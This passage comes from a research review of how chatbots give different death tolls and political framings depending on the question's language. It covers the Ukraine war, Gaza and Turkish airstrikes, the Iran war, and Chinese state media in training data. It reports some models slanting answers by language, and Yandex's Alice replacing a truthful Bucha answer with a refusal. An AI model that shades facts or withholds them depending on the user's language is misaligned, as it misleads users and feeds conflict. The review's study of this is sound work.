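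For each language, Chupilkin then calculated:

balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

If a model gave the pro-Russian statements an average of 15 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 85, the balance would be −70. A balance of 100 would mean complete agreement with the Russian side and none with the Ukrainian side, and zero would mean equal agreement with both. These are some of the results, averaged over the three models:

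| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango | −27.31 |

The answers leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages. Someone asking these models in Russian would therefore still get answers that agreed with the Ukrainian view rather than the Kremlin's, though less strongly.

The airstrike study compared only two languages, so it couldn't show which one's answers were unusual. Chupilkin's study includes 110 languages besides Russian and Ukrainian, and of the two, Ukrainian stands out. Chupilkin also gave each country a score by averaging the scores for its official languages, and the mean across countries was −47.92. Russian is three points from that mean and Ukrainian is almost 23.

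Chupilkin compared the country scores with three measures of how people and governments view the war. A correlation (*r*) runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation between countries that a straight line explains.

| Compared with | Countries | *r* | *r* squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable views of Russia in a 2024 Pew survey | 35 | 0.569 | 32% |
| Lack of support for Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.384 | 15% |
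| Aid to Ukraine relative to the donor's GDP | 41 | −0.707 | 50% |

A UN vote in favour of the resolution counted as 0, an abstention as 0.5 and a vote against as 1. On every measure, the models' answers in the local languages tend to lean less towards Ukraine where people like Russia more or governments support Ukraine less.

The correlations are less certain than they look. For the Pew survey, Chupilkin gives a 95% interval of 0.441 to 0.623, but the calculation varies only the statements and answers and keeps the 35 countries fixed. Treating the countries as a random sample would widen it to roughly 0.3 to 0.76. Many countries also share a language and so get the same score, although the correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged those countries.

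A bigger problem is that poor comprehension could look like sympathy for Russia. A model that couldn't understand the statements would rate both sides about equally, moving its balance towards zero. Since every language scored below zero, this would also make the model look more favourable to Russia. Sango, the most Russia-leaning language, is spoken in the Central African Republic and has very little text online. The country's score, −38.25, was also the most Russia-leaning. If that is the average of its two official languages, Sango and French, then French scored about −49, close to the worldwide mean. Chupilkin mentions the country's military ties with Russia, but a poor grasp of Sango could explain its score just as well.

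But comprehension can't explain the whole pattern. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia had the most pro-Ukrainian scores after Ukraine, though their languages have far less text than Russian or Mandarin. A test with nonpolitical statements, such as pairs of true and false sentences about geography, would show how much poor comprehension alone shrinks the scores in each language.

The translations are another weak point, because Chupilkin generated and checked them automatically. If "justified" came out as "understandable" in one language, agreement could rise because of the translation alone. The results held when Chupilkin removed any one pair of statements, so a single bad translation can't have produced the worldwide pattern. Chupilkin also did not preregister an analysis plan, and the 20 statements aren't a random sample of claims about the war.

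Chupilkin suggests that each side's messages may have spread into the training data, but does not trace any of them there. The scores also don't measure differences in death estimates. A model could agree more strongly with Ukraine's position when asked in Ukrainian and still give the same number of dead in both languages.

### Policy Genome's seven questions

Policy Genome, a project that audits chatbots, asked six chatbots the same seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions were about Russian disinformation, including whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. Samokhodskyi (2026), who founded the project, reports the results in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*. The European Union funded the research, and Policy Genome published the results in January.

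ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered between 86% and 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed a false claim outright. Those percentages match 18 and 20 correct answers out of 21, the total if each chatbot answered every question once in each language. In 5–19% of cases, they presented a documented fact as a matter of perspective, as when one wrote that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi's article doesn't break down these results by language, so it doesn't show whether the Western chatbots did worse in Russian.

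The differences by language come from the other two chatbots. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers (29%) used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation". Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer six of the seven English questions.

Samokhodskyi also recorded a video in which Alice wrote a truthful answer about Bucha before the software replaced it with a refusal. So the underlying model could produce the correct answer, and something else removed it. Differences between languages in a chatbot like this may therefore come from rules the company added, whatever the training data contained.

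DeepSeek's two answers are weaker evidence. If Policy Genome collected only one answer per question and language, a second run might have produced no such answers, or four. The earlier audit of Bard and Bing Chat showed that people who asked them identical English questions in 2023 often got different answers.

Samokhodskyi has a stake in the subject. In the article, Samokhodskyi describes distortions by language as a security risk and asks governments to fund continuous audits, and Policy Genome offers custom audits. The project's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the research isn't meant to prove intent or infer causes, but Samokhodskyi's article calls Alice's behaviour deliberate censorship. The video makes that a reasonable reading, but no comparable evidence shows why DeepSeek answered differently in Russian.

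### The Iran war in English and Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 from 9 to 30 March 2026 for its report *Lost in Translation*. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February. The researchers asked each chatbot every question ten times in English and ten times in Persian, and collected 800 answers. The report gives the number of questions as eight, but 800 answers would require ten.

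Most of the results concern whether the chatbots recognised antisemitic claims, which they did less readily in Persian. The researchers also asked something closer to a death toll question, which was whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war with Iran. In English, Claude described the war, and one of its answers gave 13 confirmed deaths of US service members by 19 March. In Persian, it discussed what the US would probably do if a war broke out, without saying that one had started or how many people had died. Gemini's answers differed in the same way.

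The chatbots seem to have had more information in English, whoever the victims were. Iranian attacks killed Americans, and the English answers included more deaths, which resembles the airstrike results, where tolls were higher in the targeted group's language. But that pattern doesn't fit the answers to another of ADL's questions, about Ayatollah Khomeini's view of Israel. Claude's English answer mentioned more than 2,000 dead in Iran, Lebanon and Israel, while its Persian answer was more general and didn't refer to the current war. If people got higher tolls in the victims' language, deaths in Iran should have been more prominent in Persian.

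A likely reason is that the chatbots searched the web less often when asked in Persian. The war had begun only weeks earlier, so a chatbot without search would have known nothing about it. ADL found almost 300 links in ChatGPT's English answers and none in its Persian ones. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for Claude because copying its answers removed the citations. But one of Claude's Persian answers that ADL reproduces appears to describe the war, with seven Americans killed and about 140 wounded by 13 March, so Claude could sometimes find the information. ADL writes that the cause is unclear.

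Chatbots can answer questions about fresh news in several languages. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting, including its Arabic, Russian and Turkish services. The best chatbots answered more than 90% correctly when given a list of options, and 11–13% fewer without the list. The test did not include Persian.

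ADL wrote its questions from the perspective of a user who might have encountered conspiracy theories, and it judged the answers by what it calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. Another organisation might have judged some answers differently, though whether an answer mentions the war is less a matter of judgment. The report gives examples instead of counts, so it is unclear how many of the ten Persian answers left the war out. Gemini translated the Persian answers, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20 and key answers quoted in the report.

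### The same document, judged in Russian and Ukrainian

In the Iran test, the chatbots had to find the facts themselves. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) instead gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected President Zelensky. In separate Russian and Ukrainian conversations, Smirnov, who works at Microsoft, asked the chatbot to translate the statement, explain its political meaning and describe the people who had signed it.

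The two analyses agreed on most of the facts, such as what kinds of groups had signed and which audiences they addressed. But the Russian one called the signatories a "quasi-elite" whose supervision replaced the people's mandate, which is similar to how Russian state media portray Ukrainian NGOs. The Ukrainian one called them a "professionalized pro-Western civic elite" that was restraining power from below.

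This comparison used one model and one document, with apparently one conversation per language. A second conversation in Russian might have been milder. ChatGPT also translated the document into Russian or Ukrainian before analyzing it, so the two analyses started from slightly different texts, and any slant in the translation could have carried over. Repeating each conversation 20 times and leaving out the translation step would address both problems.

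*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports another experiment, with more repetitions. Nine models had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in a simulated war, with 30 runs per scenario and language. In the "balanced" scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93% of the time in every scenario and language. Language may still influence GPT-5.2, but a model that nearly always launches leaves little room for a difference to appear. A test of death tolls would have the same weakness if it used only famous attacks that every model knows.

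In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) gave several models neutral statements in English about events in the Ukraine war and calculated whether the output was closer in meaning to Russian or Ukrainian news and Telegram posts. Each model had its own stable leaning, which standard tests of factual accuracy didn't detect. Since all the statements were in English, the study didn't test whether the user's language affects the output. But the results suggest that a model can lean towards one side even if it answers identically in every language.

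### Steady labels for human-rights reports

The strongest evidence that language matters little comes from a study of human-rights monitoring. Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, asked six models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each of 1,000 Telegram posts about the Russia–Ukraine war mentioned a human-rights violation. Half of them did. The posts stayed in Russian or Ukrainian, while the instructions were in languages including English, Chinese, Burmese and Lingala. A second set consisted of 1,000 English news reports, half of them about attacks on human-rights defenders. Professional translators wrote the instructions and native speakers checked them, which avoids the main translation problem of the airstrike study.

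The researchers scored the models with F1, which falls when a model misses violations or raises false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows how many comparisons between English and another instruction language had a statistically significant difference in the labels.

| Model | Average F1 | Standard deviation across languages | Comparisons that differed from English |
|---|---|---|---|
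| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.69 | 0.03 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.05 | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.15 | 100% |

The first four models did about equally well whatever the language of the instructions. Llama and Mistral, two small models that anyone can download and run, varied much more, and might flag a violation when the instructions were in English but miss it when they were in Burmese. Claude's and DeepSeek's labels also differed from their English ones in most comparisons, but according to Nemkova and colleagues, the differences were too small to matter much in practice.

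The researchers attribute the steadiness to alignment, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and not to size. The models they tested can't separate the two explanations, because Llama and Mistral have only 8 and 7 billion parameters, and their size could also explain why they were less steady. The version of Llama they used had also been trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek-V3, which was in the steadier group, is an open model like Llama and Mistral. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to test a small model with extensive multilingual alignment or a large one without it.

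A model can label a post the same way in every language and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 mini missed about 45% of the violations. All the models in the more consistent group also made the same mistake in every language on a few posts, such as ones that mentioned a missile strike without describing any harm to civilians.

### Reading a toll and recalling one

These results don't contradict the others, because the task was easier to do consistently. One of the posts reported that Russian forces had shelled a residential part of Kharkiv, leaving four dead and 30 injured. The evidence for a "yes" is in the post, so the instructions only need to make clear what the model should look for, and a good model can understand that in Lingala as well as in English. If asked how many deaths the post reported, the model could copy the 4.

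Without the post, the model would have to recall the attack from its training, and what it recalls or guesses can depend on the language of the question.

The 2019 statement does not specify whether the signatories were defending democracy or undermining it, so ChatGPT had to supply that judgement itself. Chupilkin's question about responsibility for the war also requires a model to supply its own judgement. Giving a model a text can therefore make its facts consistent across languages while its descriptions still vary. A chatbot might report four deaths in both languages but call the attack a massacre in one and an incident in the other.

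Even giving a number can require judgement if the sources disagree. A model given two news reports with different tolls for the same strike might follow the one in the language of the question, as the models mostly did in experiments by Ki and colleagues.

Researchers could test all of this on a current model by asking it, in Hebrew and in Arabic, for the death toll of each of the 50 Gaza strikes in the original study. They could ask first with web search turned off, then with one English news report in the prompt, and finally with a Hebrew and an Arabic report that give different tolls. A gap that appeared only in the first round would suggest a problem with recall. If the gap returned in the last round, the language of the question would also be affecting which report the model relied on, and better recall alone wouldn't fix that.

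## How one side's reporting reaches a model: training data and web search

The death toll a chatbot gives usually comes from somebody's reporting, which can reach the chatbot through its training data or through the pages a web search returns. The fullest evidence on training data comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). The paper reports six studies, five of them about China, on whether governments that control the press also influence what chatbots write in the country's language. None of the studies covered death tolls, so applying them to the airstrike results takes some care.

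### State text in an open training set

State-coordinated media is news text that a government scripts or curates, whichever outlet publishes it. For China, the researchers had 530,694 articles based on government scripts, from both party and commercial newspapers. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

They looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training set made from web pages that includes about 189 million documents in Chinese. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two assistants checked pairs that only just passed this test. One judged 86% of them to be copied text, and the other judged 95%.

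In all, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

When Waight and colleagues searched for copied text from state-coordinated articles and Chinese Wikipedia in the same way, the state-coordinated text was 12 times as common. They also report that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but that comparison is less fair because it counts copies of state articles anywhere on the web and Wikipedia articles only on Wikipedia's own site.

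Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A company that filtered out state media by web address would therefore miss most of these documents. An army's account of an airstrike could spread the same way if enough small websites copied it.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested the companies' models for traces of the same text. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models did no better on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A continuation counted as a match even if it differed from the original by almost 40%, and many of the matches were only near copies.

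The researchers later repeated the test on newer models. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, newer and larger models completed more of the phrases. Part of the increase may be because the researchers explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it.

### Training a small model on scripted news

A model can learn a text without its answers changing. To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues made three versions of Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They continued training each version on a different set of Chinese texts: news that the government had scripted, state-controlled news on similar topics that the government had not scripted, or ordinary web pages. They then gave all three the same English training in how to answer questions.

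GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the original model's on 144 questions about China and picked the answer more favourable to China's government. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model's answer was picked almost 80% of the time. If the training had changed nothing, that figure would have been about 50%. It measures how often the retrained model's answers were more favourable, but not by how much, because answers that differ by an adjective count the same as answers that contradict each other.

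All three versions became more favourable to the government, but the one trained on scripted news changed the most. After training on 64,000 articles, it answered in Chinese that China is a democracy. The original model and the version trained on web pages called China an autocracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it carried over to English, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Japanese and Korean share some tokens with Chinese. This supports the airstrike study's assumption that text in one language mainly influences answers in that language. But because some of the effect spread to other languages, a slanted Turkish press could also affect what a model writes in English.

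A referee for the journal objected that commercial models are trained on a vast mixture of propaganda, neutral text and critical text, while the last stage of this small model's training used almost nothing but propaganda. The researchers replied that state text makes up a large share of Chinese web pages on sensitive political topics, but agreed that nobody outside the companies can reproduce commercial training. They also note that the last text used in training tends to influence a model more, which probably made the effect look larger than it would be in a commercial model.

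### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models had learned from state-coordinated text, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated each pair of answers into a single language, so that nine human raters couldn't tell which answer was originally in Chinese. For 70 questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

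The second set of questions shows that GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive about everything in Chinese. The airstrike study had no such comparison.

The researchers repeated the test on more models, with an AI model as the judge. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88% for the larger Claude Opus, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. More capable models evidently still showed the difference. The pattern also appeared with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

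*Model Audit* reports the same test on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the Chinese answer was more favourable in only 59% of the comparisons, even though the model was the most pro-China of the nine in both languages. Its English answers already described the political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", so the Chinese answers could not be much more favourable.

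A comparison of death tolls would likewise miss an army's figure that a model repeated in both languages.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Most text in such a language probably comes from one country, so that country's media should strongly influence it. The list includes Israel (Hebrew) and Türkiye (Turkish), but not Arabic, which many countries share, or Kurdish.

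For each country, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet answered about 134 questions on the country, its institutions and its leaders, once in the national language and once in English. An AI judge picked the answer that was more favourable to the country. The researchers then compared the results with the press freedom index of Reporters Without Borders, averaged over 2022 and 2023:

| Press freedom | Score out of 100 | Number of countries | Examples |
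|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85 or more | 6 | Sweden, Estonia |
| Satisfactory | 70 to 85 | 5 | Italy, Czechia |
| Problematic | 55 to 70 | 16 | Israel, Ukraine, Japan |
| Difficult | 40 to 55 | 4 | Indonesia, Thailand |
| Very serious | below 40 | 6 | Türkiye, India, Vietnam |

The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour the country when they answered in its own language. For the freest countries, the two Claude models showed hardly any difference between the languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

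The article shows individual countries only as points on a chart, so we can learn more from it about groups than about Hebrew or Turkish alone. Based on the pattern, the lean towards the home government should be strongest in the group that includes Turkish and weaker in the middle group, which includes Hebrew.

The airstrike gap was almost the same for Turkish as for Hebrew. It should have been larger for Turkish if press freedom also determined GPT-3.5's death toll estimates, but both gaps are too uncertain to rule out a real difference. The gaps also depend on how GPT-3.5 answered in Arabic and Kurdish, a factor the 37-country comparison leaves out.

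A gap in Hebrew reporting can also arise without state control. Newspapers free to print what they like may still give little space to people killed by their own country's air force, because their readers are more interested in their own side.

Further tests weaken some of the obvious objections to the 37-country result. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, they generally didn't find the same link with press freedom, so the models weren't just more flattering in certain languages. The researchers also found the original pattern when they used Spanish instead of English for the comparison, and when they measured media freedom in other ways.

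*Cross-National Audit* describes a rerun on newer models, with China added as a reference point. The researchers report a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language, which means a straight line explains about 79% of the variation between countries. But press freedom also correlates with many other things, including how democratic a country is and how much independent writing exists in its language, so the correlation can't show that media control is the cause.

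In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that none of their studies could prove the claim alone, so their case rests on how well the studies fit together. They also report no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence chatbots in the past.

### Vaccination ages as a test of facts

A smaller study in the article's supplement is closer to the airstrike questions, because the models had to answer with numbers. Waight and colleagues collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries for the age at which a child should receive a particular vaccine dose. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus for each age in months, in the country's main language.

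When a country's recommended age differed from the American one, the models still gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. They were more likely to give the country's own age if few people elsewhere spoke its language. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o did so about 8% of the time for a country with 60% of a language's speakers, and 17% for a country with 98%.

So a national institution's numbers can reach a model through its language, but the effect was modest, and models usually gave a better-known number instead of the local one. This resembles Steinert and Kazenwadel's explanation for the high tolls, that models give an obscure strike the death toll of a famous attack.

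However, the vaccine questions didn't name a country. A model that answered in Japanese with the American age might have given the Japanese age if the question had said the child lived in Japan. The airstrike questions named the attacker, the date and the place, so ambiguity is a less likely explanation when a model gave the toll of another attack.

### From favourable answers to death tolls

A favourable answer doesn't necessarily contain a low death toll. A chatbot could praise an army's restraint and still report that its airstrike killed nine people. A low toll isn't always the favourable one either, since armies often overstate how many enemy fighters they have killed. Readers therefore can't use the results on favourability to predict whether a toll will be too low or too high unless they know how the government described the dead.

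The two studies also point to different kinds of influence. The Llama experiment added government text to the training data. Steinert and Kazenwadel found that death tolls were mostly missing from the Turkish press, which reported one for only one of 50 strikes. Waight and colleagues describe censorship, which removes critical text, as the other half of media control, but their experiment didn't test it.

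A model can repeat propaganda that has been added to its sources. If reports of an airstrike have been removed instead, it may deny that the strike happened, give the death toll from another attack, or guess, and the guess can be too high. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a small model on Turkish news about airstrikes, with the death tolls removed from one copy's articles, and asking both how many people died.

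The evidence on commercial models is also indirect. The phrase test suggests that GPT-4o learned from state-coordinated text, and the language comparison shows that its Chinese answers were more favourable to China. But outside researchers can't remove that text from GPT-4o's training data and see whether the difference disappears.

### Safety training as a rival explanation

After a model has learned from its training data, its developer trains it further on how to behave, including refusing some requests and treating sensitive subjects with caution. If this safety training works better in some languages than in others, a model could answer political questions differently across languages even if it had learned the same facts in each.

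There is some evidence that chatbots' caution varies by language. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh asked chatbots about politicians and political issues in Russian, Ukrainian and English, and found large differences in how individual chatbots withheld information or made false claims.

Models can also be more cautious about some governments than others. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten models to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, including Turkey, and 14% of those about freer countries.

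Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers requested against Donald Trump and refused all five against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. But models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Turkey's president. The test did not vary the language of the request, so it shows only that a model's caution can depend on which government is being criticised.

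Waight and colleagues doubt that safety training explains their results. They suspect that the values companies train into their models are mostly unsympathetic to authoritarian governments, and they cite research in which training a model against toxic output in one language also worked in others. Both points suggest safety training should reduce the differences they found.

Their newer runs give a better reason to doubt it. In the original audits, the researchers judged refusals like any other answer, so a model that refused to discuss a government in English but answered in Turkish could have looked pro-Turkish. In the reruns, they dropped every question that a model refused in either language. That removed 34% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the 37-country test and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. The link with press freedom remained, so refusals alone can't explain it, though safety training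 could still make an answer vaguer or more polite without producing a refusal.

In the airstrike study, safety training could explain missing numbers more easily than low ones. Training a model to be careful might lead it to leave out a death toll, but there is no obvious reason it would lead the model to report eight deaths instead of 12.

The amount of training text in each language only partly explains even the evasive answers. GPT-3.5 gave some in Turkish but none in Kurdish, possibly because it was trained on too little Kurdish text to learn to give them. But evasive answers were far more common in Hebrew than in Arabic, although the model was trained on far more Arabic text.

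Some developers of open models release versions from before and after safety training, which would allow a cleaner test. If both versions gave lower death tolls in Hebrew than in Arabic, safety training couldn't be the main cause of the difference.

### When pages in two languages disagree

A chatbot that searches the web relies less on its training data, but it may find pages that contradict each other. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) tested how 12 models handle such contradictions. The researchers wrote pairs of conflicting sentences and inserted them into news articles in different languages. In one example, the two sentences named different people as the original singer of an invented band. A model received up to 34 articles, about 25,000 words in total, and had to name the singer.

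The researchers then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. If a model gave the name from the Chinese sentence both times, even though the swap had changed which name that was, the language had probably determined its answer. If it gave the same name both times, something other than the language had determined it.

The models almost always gave only one name. GPT-5.2 gave both names in only 13 of 2,400 answers when the articles were long, and in none when they were short. The researchers had told the models to answer with only the full name, which discouraged them from pointing out a conflict. But when the researchers removed that instruction in some of the tests, the models still didn't mention most conflicts. The researchers also set the reasoning models to reason as little as possible, so a chatbot that reasons for longer may notice more conflicts.

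Most of the models avoided information in Russian, and several preferred Chinese. GPT-5 mini followed the English sentence over the Russian one 93 times and did the opposite four times. The models had no similar trouble when all the articles were in Russian, so poor comprehension of Russian can't explain this. They were much less likely to avoid Turkish, and with long articles they showed no clear preference between Turkish and English.

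Language appears to have mattered much more than Östling and Kurfalı suggest. They write that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but they compare GPT-5 mini's 97 language-driven choices between English and Russian with a maximum of 1,200, the total for all ten language pairs. By their description, one pair had 4 topics × 6 combinations of names × 5 question languages, or 120 comparisons, so language decided about 81% of them. The typical share was lower, because this was the highest count for any model and language pair.

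Several models also preferred information in the language of the question. GPT-5 nano almost never chose a Russian sentence over one in another language unless the question was in Russian too. This agrees with the experiments by Ki and colleagues.

The Turkish strike on Sinjar in August 2018 shows how this could affect a death toll. One Turkish report gave a toll of one, and GED lists five deaths. If a chatbot found the Turkish report and an English one that gave five, it might well print one of the numbers without mentioning the other. Asking in Turkish could make the lower number more likely. This is a prediction, because the experiment used invented names instead of death tolls and didn't include Hebrew, Arabic or Kurdish. A chatbot may also rely on a well-known news agency over an unfamiliar site, whatever the language.

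### Gaps in what a search can find

Sometimes a search finds no good source. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, studied why chatbots sometimes cite the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. One theory is that Russia floods the web with text for chatbots to pick up, a tactic known as LLM grooming. The other is that chatbots cite these sites when asked about data voids, topics on which credible sources have published so little that poor ones fill the search results.

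In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in English, repeating each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network. Only four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had earlier reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, but NewsGuard had used obscure questions.

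Nearly all the citations came from very specific questions. NewsGuard's own questions led to 14 of them, and the other 20 came from questions that the researchers matched to details found only in Pravda stories. Questions about widely debunked claims, which reputable outlets had covered, produced almost none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

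That argument has a weak point, since a campaign could target the topics nobody else covers. The researchers acknowledge this but note that the Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The study also used only 13 questions, all in English, so it can't show whether the gaps are larger in Russian. Still, its explanation fits the results better than successful grooming does.

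A single airstrike that killed two people is a narrow topic too, and reports on it may be missing in only one language. For most of the 50 Turkish strikes, a search in Turkish might find an army statement and little else, while a search in English could find an agency report with a death toll. Governments can also create such gaps by censoring reports or keeping journalists away, even if they publish nothing for chatbots to copy.

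A broader definition of state influence produces much higher numbers. In late 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that argues for a hard line against US adversaries, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Israel and Hamas, Russia and Ukraine, and China and Taiwan. Each question ended with an instruction to cite sources. The think tank found what it calls state-aligned propaganda in 57% of the answers, with Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency among the most common sources.

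A death toll cited to one of these outlets can still be correct. Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, may just be repeating the Gaza Health Ministry's count. An outlet's incentives also depend on who carried out the strike. Anadolu has a reason to play down deaths from Turkish airstrikes in northern Iraq, but not deaths from Israeli airstrikes in Gaza.

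## What the differences may do to users, and how a chatbot could answer fairly

Whether a death toll comes from training data or from a web page, the user mostly sees a number and a few confident sentences around it. Steinert and Kazenwadel argue that this could make conflicts worse, in four steps:

1. People ask a chatbot in their own language, because that is easiest.
2. Citizens of the attacking state get lower tolls, or denials, and underestimate what their air force has done. Governments rely on public support and loyal troops to wage war, so what these citizens believe matters.
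3. The targeted group gets higher tolls and reads more about dead children, so the strikes seem especially brutal and indiscriminate.
4. The two publics blame each other more, and the grievances feed the conflict.

The researchers add that users can't easily notice the problem. A newspaper reader usually knows whose paper it is and can allow for that. ChatGPT has the same name and the same even tone in Hebrew and Arabic, so users see no sign that speakers of the other language are getting a different number.

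The argument's second step needs a correction, because GPT-3.5's tolls for Gaza were probably too high even in Hebrew. An Israeli who got a number may therefore have overestimated the deaths, though by less than an Arabic speaker. The denials support the argument better, because a person who reads that no strike took place underestimates the toll.

Steinert and Kazenwadel also cite research from 2017 which found that civil wars are more common between groups divided by language than between groups divided by religion. They suggest this may be partly because people who speak different languages get different information. Chatbots can't have caused that pattern, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2017, but they could add to it.

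### How many people would see these answers

The best recent figures on chatbot use for news come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a yearly international survey. In 2026, 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news.

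Use is also higher among people with strong political views, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. Steinert and Kazenwadel cite earlier research in which ChatGPT users were younger, better educated and more knowledgeable about politics than other people. Such users may be better at spotting a slanted answer, but they may also care and talk more about the war.

The 10% probably understates how many people could see a wrong toll. Someone who asks about a 2014 airstrike may think of it as history rather than news. The institute also notes that Google restricts its AI summaries for breaking news but shows them for more general questions about the same events, so a person could read an AI-written death toll without opening a chatbot.

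Many chatbot users say they check sources. In the 27 markets where the institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original report. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so the 4% is between 37% and 53% of those users, allowing for rounding. People who click through from chatbots were more likely to do so to verify the news or learn about its source than people who click through from search engines or social media.

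This weakens the claim that users can't tell whose account they are reading, at least when a chatbot provides links. ChatGPT didn't provide any in the Anti-Defamation League's Persian test.

A third of users ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable, and this use ranks especially high in Turkey, where press freedom is low. If the language of the question also affects those judgments, a Turkish speaker who doubts a newspaper's account of a strike might get the same slant from the chatbot.

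### Whether people ask in their own language

Steinert and Kazenwadel assume that people question chatbots in their own language and offer no data to support this. The assumption is reasonable for people who speak only one language, but many Kurds in Turkey also speak Turkish, and might well use it if a chatbot handles Kurdish badly. They would then get the answer given in the attacker's language, and the gap between the two publics would shrink.

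In the Reuters Institute survey, a third of people who use chatbots for news said that one reason was to translate news into their preferred language. This suggests that people want to read in their own language. It also means some of them are using chatbots to read foreign reporting they couldn't have read before, which could give the two sides more similar information.

### Whether the answers change beliefs

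Nobody appears to have measured whether death tolls that differ by language change what people believe about a war. Steinert and Kazenwadel put questions to a model but did not study its users. Chupilkin found that the views expressed in models' answers about the Ukraine war vary by language, but left the effect on people's beliefs to future studies with human participants.

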